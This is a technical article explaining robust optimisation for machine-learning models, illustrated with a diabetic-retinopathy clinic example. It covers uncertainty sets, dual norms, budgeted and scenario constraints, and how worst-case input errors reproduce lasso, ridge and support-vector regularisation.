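# Worst-case fitting of machine-learning models with uncertain inputs and parameters

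## Learning as optimisation, and uncertainty described by sets

Worst-case fitting is a way of choosing a machine-learning model when some of the numbers behind it are uncertain. Ordinary fitting treats the training data, the model's future inputs and its parameters as exact. Worst-case fitting replaces each uncertain number with a set of possible values and selects the model that performs best under the worst values the sets allow. The technique comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics used in finance, engineering and statistics. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, trace much of the field's motivation to control engineering, and its rapid growth to work by Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui in the late 1990s.

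### Fitting a model

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which of its diabetic patients will show damage to the retina within ten years. For each past patient, it has recorded a few measured quantities, called features, such as age and fasting blood glucose. Together, the features make up the input x. The clinic has also recorded each patient's outcome, called the label y, which is 1 for damage and 0 for none. A model is a formula f(x, θ) that turns the input into a prediction, and its adjustable numbers θ are called parameters. A linear model has one parameter (a weight) per feature plus a constant, while a large neural network has billions of parameters.

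A loss function puts a number on each mistake. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, use the squared loss (y − f(x, θ))² in their opening example. With that loss, a prediction of 0.8 for a patient whose label is 1 costs 0.04, and a prediction of 0.1 costs 0.81. Training means searching for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

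L(θ) = (1/n) × the sum over i of loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, θ))

Usually a computer searches by gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change in θ that lowers the average loss fastest.

The clinic wants a low expected loss on patients it has not yet seen. Nobody can compute that loss, because the distribution of patients is unknown, so the average training loss stands in for it. A flexible model can overfit, pushing its training loss towards zero by fitting the quirks of the patients on file and then doing badly on new ones. The standard check is to measure the test accuracy, which is the share of patients the model classifies correctly in a test set kept out of both training and the choice between models.

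This check can miss a problem when one faulty instrument measured both the training patients and the test patients. Test accuracy will look fine, but accuracy may then fall at a hospital with a better instrument. Duarte and colleagues say the real source of systematic uncertainty is this kind of mismatch between the data analysts use to characterise a classifier and the data they later apply it to.

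### Randomness and ignorance

A fasting glucose measurement is uncertain in two ways. It varies randomly, and it has a fixed bias that differs between laboratories. A person's level varies from day to day around a personal set point (Gounden and Moodley, 2025, *What’s in a number*), and the measuring method adds random scatter, even when the same machine runs the same sample twice. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2017) puts the day-to-day variation at 5.7% and the scatter of the method at 2.5%, which combine to about 6.2%. The bias ranges from −6% to +7% across laboratories.

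Suppose a person's blood glucose set point is 6.8 millimoles per litre, a little under the 7.0 at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A single reading from an unbiased instrument will typically differ from 6.8 by about 0.4, in either direction. Averaging readings from nine mornings cuts the typical error to a third of that. But if the instrument reads 7% high, the average settles near 7.3, above the diagnostic threshold. Taking a thousand more readings would make the clinic more confident in that figure without correcting it.

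The day-to-day scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself. Averaging locates the set point but doesn't make tomorrow's reading more predictable. The instrument's bias is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Someone could in principle reduce it by learning more, in this case by measuring a reference sample of known concentration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may consider both answers equally likely in each case, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

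The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features are recorded and which model is used. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome once the features are fixed, and everything else as epistemic. By that definition, a die roll is purely random to someone who records nothing about the throw, but not random at all to someone who could measure every rotation. Glucose might likewise appear less random if the clinic recorded sleep and diet. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model can capture structure that a simpler one treats as noise. It also warns against equating aleatoric with statistical error and epistemic with systematic error, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the terms in each pair as synonyms.

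Many machine-learning papers take "reducible" to mean reducible by collecting more training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this reading is inconsistent with the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an example in which every training input is 0 and each training label is a fair coin toss, while the label at input 1 is a hidden bit that never changes. The training examples carry no information about the hidden bit, however many are collected, but one observation at input 1 reveals it.

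Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data removes. An instrument's bias is of the second kind, because more measurements from the same instrument do not help, but one good reference sample does. The looser definition, under which any kind of learning counts, still holds despite the counterexample.

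### Where ignorance enters a model

Ignorance can enter through the inputs, the labels or the parameters. An uncalibrated glucose meter is an everyday source of error in the inputs, and its effect reaches beyond the single reading. Two patients with the same recorded glucose may have different true levels, so outcomes among patients who look identical on paper spread more widely than exact readings would make them. Where the outcome depends on the true value Z and not on the recorded value x, Gruber and colleagues split that spread into two terms:

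Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | Z) | x ] + Var( E[Y | Z] | x )

The first term is the average variance that would remain if the true value were known. The second is the extra variance from knowing only the recorded value.

People make mistakes when they assign labels. A doctor grading retinal photographs will mark some healthy eyes as damaged and some damaged eyes as healthy. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes models in which hard items and unreliable annotators jointly produce such errors, and also cites a growing body of work questioning whether every item has a single true label. Errors can distort the recorded rate of damage even when the doctor is equally likely to misjudge healthy and damaged eyes. If 20% of eyes are damaged and the doctor misjudges one in ten of each kind, the labels will show damage in about 26% however many eyes are graded, because they count the 18% whose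 damage the doctor caught plus a tenth of the healthy 80%.

The parameters are uncertain because the clinic enrolled only five hundred patients, and a different five hundred would have produced somewhat different weights. Enrolling more patients reduces this uncertainty, provided the model has the right form. If the true relation between glucose and eye damage is curved and the model is a straight line, no weight is correct, however much data the clinic collects.

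### The worst-case problem

Modellers traditionally describe the instrument's bias with a probability distribution. A uniform distribution from −6% to +7%, for example, commits the modeller to a 54% chance that the instrument reads high, but the range alone does not support that figure.

An uncertainty set is a weaker commitment. It is the set U of values that the modeller allows an uncertain quantity u to take, with no probabilities attached. For the bias, U is the interval from −6 to +7, in per cent. Intervals are perhaps the simplest model of epistemic uncertainty, as Shariatmadar, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty*, remark, since they take only a lower and an upper bound. Crespo (2026), in *Robust Design in the Presence of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a NASA paper on engineering design, gives random quantities a distribution and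 unknown constants a bounded set, and suggests that sets are the more suitable description of ignorance. Not everyone sees a need for the division. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report the Bayesian reply that someone who must decide now may have no use for knowing which kind of uncertainty they face. (Whether it is sensible to plan for the worst member of a set is a further dispute, which comes up most sharply over uncertain labels.)

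Write L(θ, u) for the average loss when the parameters are θ and the uncertain quantity has the value u. Ordinary fitting fixes u at its recorded or assumed value and minimises over θ alone, which yields the nominal model. Worst-case fitting solves a different problem:

min over θ of [ max over u in U of L(θ, u) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any u in U can produce for a given θ. The outer minimum selects the θ whose worst-case loss is smallest. The order matters because the modeller must choose one θ for every u in U before knowing which u will occur.

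A case with one parameter can be solved by hand. Let θ be the correction, in percentage points, that the clinic applies for its instrument's bias, and let the loss be the size of the remaining error, |θ − u|. The nominal choice θ = 0 applies no correction, and its worst-case loss is 7, at u = 7. Raising θ to 0.5 makes the loss 6.5 at both ends of the interval, and moving θ either way from there increases the loss at one end, so 0.5 is the worst-case fit. If the order of the minimum and maximum were reversed, the clinic would see u first, set θ equal to it and have zero loss.

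The same problem has a second form, with a constraint:

minimise t over θ and t, subject to L(θ, u) ≤ t for every u in U

The extra variable t is an upper bound on the loss. For a fixed θ, t satisfies all the constraints exactly when it is at least max over u of L(θ, u), so the smallest such t is the worst-case loss of that θ. Minimising over θ as well gives the smallest worst-case loss, so the two forms agree. In the clinic's case, the constraints for the two ends of the interval are θ + 6 ≤ t and 7 − θ ≤ t. Adding them gives 13 ≤ 2t, so t is at least 6.5, and θ = 0.5 attains this value.

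Bertsimas and colleagues use this device to move an uncertain objective into the constraints, so that every robust problem has the same standard form, with a known objective and constraints that must hold for all u in U. An interval contains infinitely many values, so the problem has infinitely many constraints, and solving it depends on replacing them with a finite number. Bertsimas and colleagues also distinguish robust optimisation, which includes the uncertainty from the start, from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst first solves the nominal problem and then checks how much the solution's objective value changes when the data change slightly.

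### Neighbouring approaches

Stochastic optimisation starts from a known probability distribution for u and minimises the expected loss E[L(θ, u)]. The clinic could do this if it had records of the biases of several hundred similar instruments. With the loss |θ − u|, the best correction would then be the median bias, which may be far from 0.5. A rare extreme has little effect on this expected loss, but worst-case fitting gives it full weight regardless of its probability. Bertsimas and colleagues place George Dantzig's early work in stochastic optimisation, whereas Crespo places it in robust optimisation.

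A chance constraint also needs a distribution, but it permits failure at a stated rate. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of an investor who divides one unit of wealth between risky assets and cash. Under a chance constraint, the portfolio must end up worth at least 1 with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the tolerable chance of a loss. Under a robust constraint, it must be worth at least 1 for every combination of returns in an uncertainty set, without using probabilities. Crespo combines the two by requiring that the probability of violating a requirement, taken over the random quantities, stay below a limit for every value in the set of unknown constants. This would suit the glucose readings, with a distribution for the daily scatter and a set for the bias.

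Robust statistics, despite its name, deals with a different problem, that of a few grossly wrong observations. Suppose a nurse enters five readings as 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 52, omitting the decimal point in the last. Their mean is 14.6 and their median is 5.3. Fitting a single number by squared loss gives the mean, which is why Duarte and colleagues call that loss very sensitive to outliers. Fitting it by absolute loss gives the median. The Huber loss is a compromise, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so outliers have limited influence and the function is still smooth enough for gradient methods.

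Worst-case fitting, by contrast, is sensitive to extreme values. Extending the clinic's uncertainty set to include a bias of +20% raises the best correction from 0.5 to 7, while adding one more extreme value to a long list of biases would hardly change their median. Crespo lists this sensitivity to the chosen set among the drawbacks of robust optimisation.

### Norms and dual norms

The bias was a single number, so an interval was enough to describe it. When several numbers are uncertain at once, such as the errors in a patient's glucose and blood pressure (after rescaling to comparable units), the modeller needs to measure the size of the combined error. A norm does this by assigning each vector u, which is a list of numbers, a size ‖u‖. Only the zero vector has size zero, doubling a vector doubles its size, and the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. The vectors with norm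 at most ρ form an uncertainty set of radius ρ.

The choice of norm determines the shape of the set. The ℓ₁ norm sums the absolute values of the entries, so the limit applies to the combined size of the errors. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, so each error can reach the limit regardless of the others.

If a linear model has weights w = (3, −4), an input error u = (u₁, u₂) shifts its score by the inner product w·u = 3u₁ − 4u₂. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest such shift when u has norm at most one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each input can change by at most 1, so the largest shift is 3 + 4 = 7, which comes from raising the first input by 1 and lowering the second by 1. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the absolute values of the two errors can sum to at most 1, so the largest shift is 4, which comes from lowering only the second input, whose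 weight is larger in absolute value.

| Norm limiting the error u | Size of (3, −4) in that norm | Shape of the set ‖u‖ ≤ 1 | Error with the largest shift | Dual norm of (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 7 | diamond | (0, −1) | 4 |
| ℓ₂ | 5 | disc | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | square | (1, −1) | 7 |

The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ₂ norm is its own dual. If the radius is ρ instead of 1, the largest shift is ρ‖w‖∗. This one number bounds the effect of infinitely many possible errors, which is why dual norms appear when Bertsimas and colleagues rewrite robust linear problems in a form that a computer can solve.

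## Turning an uncertain constraint into one that can be solved

Robust optimisation uses a formula to find the worst case of an uncertain constraint and imposes the constraint only there. A solver cannot check the infinitely many constraints of a robust problem one by one, and checking only the extremes rarely helps. When 200 numbers each range over an interval, the worst case of a linear constraint lies at some combination of endpoints, but there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰.

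### The robust counterpart

Suppose the clinic has 12 hours of nurse time in a day and plans one screening session of about 3 hours and two laser-treatment sessions of about 4 hours each. The plan needs about 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 hours. In linear programming, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, the time limit has the form a·x ≤ b, where x = (1, 2) is the plan, a = (3, 4) contains the session lengths and b = 12 is the time available. In model fitting, the parameters θ replace x, and a and b contain data.

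Now let the session lengths be uncertain. Write ā for their nominal values, and let the true a lie anywhere within a distance ρ of ā in some norm, so that a = ā + u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. Then a·x = ā·x + u·x. Only the second term varies, and its largest value is ρ‖x‖∗, by the definition of the dual norm. The constraint therefore holds for every allowed a exactly when

ā·x + ρ‖x‖∗ ≤ b

One ordinary constraint has replaced infinitely many. Doing the same for every uncertain constraint gives what Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, call the robust counterpart of the problem. The added term is a safety margin. It depends on x, so the solver can shrink it by choosing a different plan. (When the constraint bounds a training loss, a similar margin becomes a penalty on the size of the parameters.)

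The margin also keeps the problem convex. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two solutions that meet the constraints also meets them, and its loss is no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. A search that keeps reducing the loss therefore ends at the best solution instead of getting stuck at one that is only better than those nearby.

How the modeller writes the constraints matters more with uncertain data than with exact data. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, show that the counterpart is the same whether or not the errors in different constraints are linked. Suppose the clinic bounds each patient's loss in a separate constraint and then adds up the bounds. The total may combine a reading 7% too high for one patient with a reading 6% too low for another, though a single biased instrument cannot produce both. Putting the average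 loss into one constraint avoids this.

### Intervals, ellipsoids and budgets

Intervals came first. A. L. Soyster published a short note in 1973 on linear programs whose columns of coefficients vary within given sets, and showed that protecting against all of them amounts to setting every coefficient to its largest value. More generally, if each coefficient aⱼ may lie anywhere within δⱼ of its nominal value, the counterpart is

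ā·x + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

Absolute values are not linear, but replacing each |xⱼ| with an extra variable yⱼ, where −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, makes the problem an ordinary linear program again. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that with these extra variables, a limit on the sum of n absolute values takes 2n + 1 linear inequalities instead of 2ⁿ.

In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1999) described Soyster's case as extremely conservative because it assumes that every coefficient is at its worst at once. They preferred to let the coefficients vary within an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. At about the same time, El Ghaoui, with Hervé Lebret and François Oustry, developed the robust approach, including a version of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model.

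For an ellipsoid whose shape comes from a matrix V and whose size is Ω, the counterpart is

ā·x + Ω√(xᵀVx) ≤ b

If V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, which records how much their errors vary and how they vary together, the square root is the standard deviation of a·x, and Ω is the number of standard deviations kept as a safety margin. For normally distributed errors, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, show that the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is about 1.1% at Ω = 3. The square root turns the problem into a conic quadratic program, a convex type that modern solvers handle at large scale. However, the problem is no longer linear, which is a drawback when x must consist of whole numbers, because integer problems are already hard with linear constraints.

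Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept the intervals and limited how many coefficients can go wrong together. Their budget of uncertainty, Γ, allows at most Γ coefficients to take their worst values at once. (If Γ is not a whole number, one further coefficient can move part of the way.) The margin is then the largest value of

Σ δⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 and Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ

where zⱼ is the fraction of its full deviation that coefficient j takes. For a whole-number Γ, this is just the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|.

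A maximum inside a constraint is awkward, because the worst choice of z changes with x. Linear programming duality removes it. Take any non-negative numbers λ and pⱼ such that λ + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ| for every j. Then for every allowed z,

Σ δⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ ≤ Σ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σ pⱼ

The right-hand side does not contain z, and duality guarantees that the best choice of λ and p makes it equal to the maximum. The counterpart is therefore

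ā·x + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, with λ + pⱼ ≥ δⱼyⱼ, −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ and λ, pⱼ ≥ 0

Every expression here is linear in x, y, λ and p. The solver searches for λ and p along with x, and any values that satisfy the inequalities prove that x is safe.

The clinic's plan shows how much the shape of the set matters, even with the same half-hour of uncertainty each time.

| Allowed session lengths | Margin for x = (1, 2) | Worst-case hours | Within 12? |
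|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal values only | 0 | 11 | yes |
| Each within 0.5 of nominal | 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 | 12.5 | no |
| Ball of radius 0.5 around the nominal values | 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12 | about 12.12 | no |
| Each within 0.5 of nominal, Γ = 1 | larger of 0.5 and 1 = 1 | 12 | yes, exactly |

The plan is feasible under the budget because the budget excludes days when both kinds of session overrun fully. On such a day the nurses would need 12.5 hours and the plan would fail, so how useful the budget is depends on how rare those days are.

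### How often a budgeted constraint fails

Bertsimas and Sim answered this for errors that are independent of one another, symmetric about zero and confined to their intervals. Scale each error to lie between −1 and 1, and call it ηⱼ. If x satisfies the counterpart, the true constraint can fail only if

Σ γⱼηⱼ > Γ

for certain weights γⱼ between 0 and 1. Large sums like this are rare because independent errors tend to cancel. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the chance by exp(−sΓ) times the product of the n averages E[exp(sγⱼηⱼ)], where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. Symmetry keeps each average at or below exp(s²/2). The bound is then exp(ns²/2 − sΓ), and it is smallest at s = Γ/n, which gives

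chance of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

With 200 uncertain coefficients, getting this bound below 1% requires Γ = 42.9, so the modeller protects against about a fifth of the coefficients taking their worst values. The required Γ grows only with the square root of the number of coefficients, so with 20,000 coefficients it would be about 429, or 2% of them.

Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound, which lowers the figure for 200 coefficients to 33.9. This bound corresponds to the hardest case, in which every error is equally likely to be at either end of its interval, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of getting at least 34 more heads than tails in 200 tosses is just under 1%.

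Both bounds depend heavily on independence. If one miscalibrated instrument supplied all 200 coefficients, their errors would be high together or low together, and a constraint with Γ = 42.9 could fail up to half the time. The budget set still protects against every combination inside it, whatever the cause of the errors, but the 1% figure no longer applies. (Choosing a radius or budget from data is a separate problem.)

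### Tests on linear problems

The best-known evidence that nominal solutions can be fragile comes from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs for testing solvers. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 of its problems. They treated coefficients in equality constraints and simple fractions such as 1/2 as exact, since these probably reflect a problem's structure. They assumed that coefficients such as 8.598819 were measurements or forecasts, and therefore uncertain.

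They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that the violation exceeded 100% in six of these and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and one of the constraints shows how such a tiny error can matter. At the nominal solution, one exact term of about 104,958 nearly cancels seven uncertain terms that add up to about −104,935, leaving the 23.4 that the constraint requires. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain terms can shift the total by 105, which is about 450% of the requirement. Even with independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, and in 18% of trials it failed by more than 150%.

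By comparison, robust solutions that protected against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report similar results for intervals and ellipsoids. They attribute this to the large region of nearly optimal solutions that practical problems often have. The nominal solution is on the edge of that region, where a small change in the data can make it unacceptable, while the robust solution is further inside.

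Nobody in the study measured the real errors in these coefficients. The uncertain ones were inferred from how the numbers looked. The 13 failures therefore show how sensitive the solutions were to small errors, but do not estimate how often real plans fail.

Protection against uncertainty can cost more when the alternatives are worse. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a drug company that can get an active ingredient from either of two raw materials. The nominal plan uses only the cheaper material, whose active-ingredient content may be off by 2%, and has a predicted profit of $8,820. If the content is 2% low, the company makes less of the drug and earns only $6,929. The robust plan uses only the slightly more expensive material, whose content varies by just 0.5%. It earns $8,295, about 6% less than the nominal plan's predicted profit.

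Bertsimas and Sim coined the phrase "price of robustness" for the nominal performance given up for protection. They measured it in a knapsack problem, where a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10%. The best unprotected load was worth 5,592. Full protection, with Γ = 200, reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ = 36.8, the load was worth 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57% by the tighter bound.

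Full protection here allows for every item weighing 10% more, which has the same effect as lowering the weight limit by about 9%. The total value falls by less than that because the planner drops the least worthwhile items first. Most of this loss comes from protecting against combinations of weights that are extremely unlikely if the weights vary independently.

A robust set can also conveniently replace a probability model. Bertsimas and colleagues divided wealth between cash and ten risky assets, using 300 months of past returns. Minimising the exact probability of a loss took 5.2 hours for eight problems, while solving 600 robust problems took just under ten minutes. The exact method reduced the probability of a loss by at most two or three percentage points compared with the robust methods. When they randomly changed the returns by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact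 method every time. The changes barely affected portfolios based on a budget set, which had looked rather cautious at first.

### Sampling the constraints

The scenario approach replaces the infinite list of constraints with a random sample. The modeller draws N values u₁, …, u_N of the uncertain quantity from a probability distribution and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint for all N. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that for a convex problem, a large enough sample leaves only a small share of the original constraints unsatisfied. The method is still used to design controllers, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026).

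The guarantee involves two probabilities. The violation probability, V, is the chance that a newly drawn u breaks the constraint at the chosen solution. V itself depends on luck, because an unrepresentative sample can lead to a poor solution. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the chance of such bad luck:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

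where d is the number of decision variables and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The number d matters because a convex problem has at most d support constraints, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains. These are the sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. For some problems the bound is exact, so nobody can improve it in general.

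Suppose the clinic could measure the biases of instruments drawn at random from a manufacturer's output. The clinic chooses two decision variables, the correction θ and a limit t on the remaining error, to make t as small as possible subject to |θ − uᵢ| ≤ t for each sampled bias uᵢ. The lowest and highest sampled biases give the support constraints, and the best θ is halfway between them. By the formula, 662 instruments are enough for the clinic to be 99% confident that at most 1% of the manufacturer's instruments have a remaining error above t.

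This guarantee requires the scenarios to be independent draws from the distribution that the clinic will later face, so it no longer holds if the manufacturer changes its production line. Unlike the Γ bound, it does not require symmetric errors or independence between the coefficients within a scenario. Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how badly the constraint fails in the remaining 1% of cases.

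### Where linearity and convexity matter

The dual-norm formula requires a constraint that is linear in the uncertain quantity. A linear model meets this condition for input errors, since an error u shifts the score by w·u. A neural network's output is not linear in its inputs or parameters, so neither the formula nor the Γ bound that depends on it applies. The NETLIB study found that robustness worsened the objective only slightly, but it tested linear programs, so it gives no estimate for networks.

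Even a small departure from linearity can make the worst case hard to find. Ben-Tal and colleagues give an example that amounts to checking whether

‖Bz‖₁ ≤ 1 for every z with entries between −1 and 1

where B is a known matrix. The left side is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, and checking it is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time exists only if P = NP. Computing the maximum to within 4% is also NP-hard. Since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s), and max(0, s) is a standard building block of neural networks, this sum is itself a small network with one hidden layer and input z.

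Even when a constraint is convex in x, the worst-case search over u can still be hard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that convex quadratic constraints remain solvable when the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid, but become NP-hard for general intersections of ellipsoids. They also showed that some hard cases can be approximated well. For convex quadratic constraints with interval uncertainty, they give a solvable problem whose feasible solutions are all robust. Any solution it excludes would no longer be robust if the intervals were π/2 (about 1.57) times as wide.

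Campi and Garatti's scenario bound allows non-linear constraints, but it requires the problem to be convex in the decision variables, and training a neural network is not. Even if it were, a model with a billion parameters would need more than 100 billion scenarios at ε = 1%, which is impractical. Other researchers have extended the approach to non-convex problems, for example in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019), but without convexity the number of decision variables no longer limits the number of support constraints.

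Random sampling can still test a network after training, when its parameters are fixed. If the network's true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 459 fresh, independent draws would be less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. This test works for any number of parameters and does not require linearity or convexity. However, it covers typical draws from the chosen distribution and can easily miss a rare worst case.

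## Uncertain inputs and the equivalence with regularisation

For a linear model with errors in its inputs, a short formula gives the worst case, so no search is needed. Minimising this worst case closely resembles regularisation, a much older technique that adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss. For some uncertainty sets the two problems are the same, and some researchers have argued from this that regularised models predict well on new data because they are robust.

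### The worst shift of an input

Write β for the weights of a linear model, so that its prediction is x·β. Suppose the recorded input x may be wrong by any u with ‖u‖ ≤ δ. The prediction error is then

y − (x + u)·β = (y − x·β) − u·β

As in an uncertain linear constraint, only u·β varies, here from −δ‖β‖∗ to δ‖β‖∗. The worst value is the one that makes the residual, y − x·β, larger in size. Therefore

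max over ‖u‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + u)·β)² = (|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖∗)²

With input x = (1, 2), coefficients β = (1, −1) and target y = 1, the prediction is −1, the residual is 2 and the squared error is 4. If each feature can move by up to 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm of the shift is at most 0.1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ₁ norm, and the ℓ₁ norm of β is 2, so the residual can grow by up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the squared error can reach 2.2² = 4.84. The shift (−0.1, 0.1) attains this value because it moves the input to (0.9, 2.1) and the prediction to −1.2.

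Averaging the formula over n patients with residuals rᵢ and expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ rᵢ² + 2δ‖β‖∗ × (1/n) Σ |rᵢ| + δ²‖β‖∗²

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the other two grow with the size of the weights. Two standard forms of regularisation also add a term that grows with the weights. Ridge regression adds λ‖β‖₂² to the average squared error, and lasso adds λ‖β‖₁, where the modeller chooses λ. Both shrink the weights, and lasso also sets many of them to exactly zero, so the model uses only a few features. The worst-case loss differs from both in its middle term, which multiplies the size of the weights by the average residual, so large weights increase the loss more when the model fits badly.

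*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to other convex losses. For classification with labels −1 and +1, where the loss falls as y(x·β) rises, the worst shift lowers y(x·β) by δ‖β‖∗.

### Sets that reproduce lasso and ridge

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, found an uncertainty set that gives the lasso penalty exactly. Put the training inputs in a table X with one row per patient and one column per feature, and let Δ be the table of errors. Each column of Δ may be any vector of ℓ₂ length at most c, regardless of the other columns. The loss is the length of the vector of residuals. Then

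max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁

The errors change the residual vector by Δβ, the sum of the columns of Δ multiplied by their weights. The length of this change is at most c‖β‖₁, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal because every column of errors can lie along the residual vector, with whichever sign lengthens it.

For example, suppose two patients have residuals of 3 and 4, so the residual vector has length 5. Let β = (1, −1) and c = 0.5. The worst errors lower the first feature by 0.3 for the first patient and by 0.4 for the second, whom the model already fits worse, and raise the second feature by the same amounts. The residuals become 3.6 and 4.8, and the length rises to 6, which is 5 + 0.5 × 2.

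Strictly speaking, this is the square-root lasso, because the loss is the length of the residual vector, not its square. It has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso, but with different penalty coefficients. If the solution of the robust problem leaves a residual vector of length R > 0, it also minimises the sum of squared errors plus 2Rc‖β‖₁. The conversion depends on R, so one cannot work out the size of the corresponding input errors from a lasso coefficient alone.

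The limit c can also differ between features, which gives each weight its own penalty coefficient. The clinic knows its patients' ages, so it could penalise the weight on glucose and leave the weight on age unpenalised. Xu and colleagues also use the set to explain why lasso drops features. A feature gets zero weight if some allowed error would make it irrelevant, for instance by removing its small overlap with the outcome and with the features the model uses.

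A limit on all the errors together gives a ridge-type penalty. If the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ is at most c, the worst-case loss is ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₂. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied this case in their work on robust least squares. The loss is again an unsquared norm, so the problem matches ridge regression only after the coefficient is changed.

### Support vector machines and a shared budget

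A support vector machine classifies a patient by the sign of x·β + b. Training usually minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(x·β + b)), plus a penalty on the size of β. The hinge loss is zero when y(x·β + b) is at least 1 and rises linearly as it falls below 1.

In Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, the training inputs share one budget, so the norms of all the patients' errors may add up to at most c. The worst-case total loss is then

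Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(xᵢ·β + b)) + c‖β‖∗

Moving one patient's input by a distance d raises that patient's loss by at most d‖β‖∗, so the whole budget can add at most c‖β‖∗. Moving a single misclassified patient's input by the full budget c can add exactly that much, because that patient's loss is on the rising part of the hinge. The result therefore requires non-separable data, meaning that no choice of β and b classifies every training patient correctly. With separable data, all the patients may be on the flat part, where some of the movement adds no loss, and the penalty is then only an upper bound.

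Giving each patient a separate budget of c leads to a different problem. Suppose ‖β‖∗ = 1, c = 0.3, and three patients have the values of y(x·β + b) shown here.

| y(x·β + b) | Loss as recorded | Worst case, shared budget | Worst case, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With 500 patients, separate budgets can increase the loss by up to 500 times as much as a shared one. The increase is not a fixed multiple of ‖β‖∗, since it depends on how many patients are on or near the rising part of the hinge. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative, and suggest that this is why ordinary regularised classifiers often outperformed classifiers trained with separate budgets when the errors were noise rather than deliberate attacks. If every reading really can be off by 0.3, separate budgets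 describe the individual errors correctly, but they are conservative because they allow all 500 errors to raise the loss at once.

### Counting protection twice

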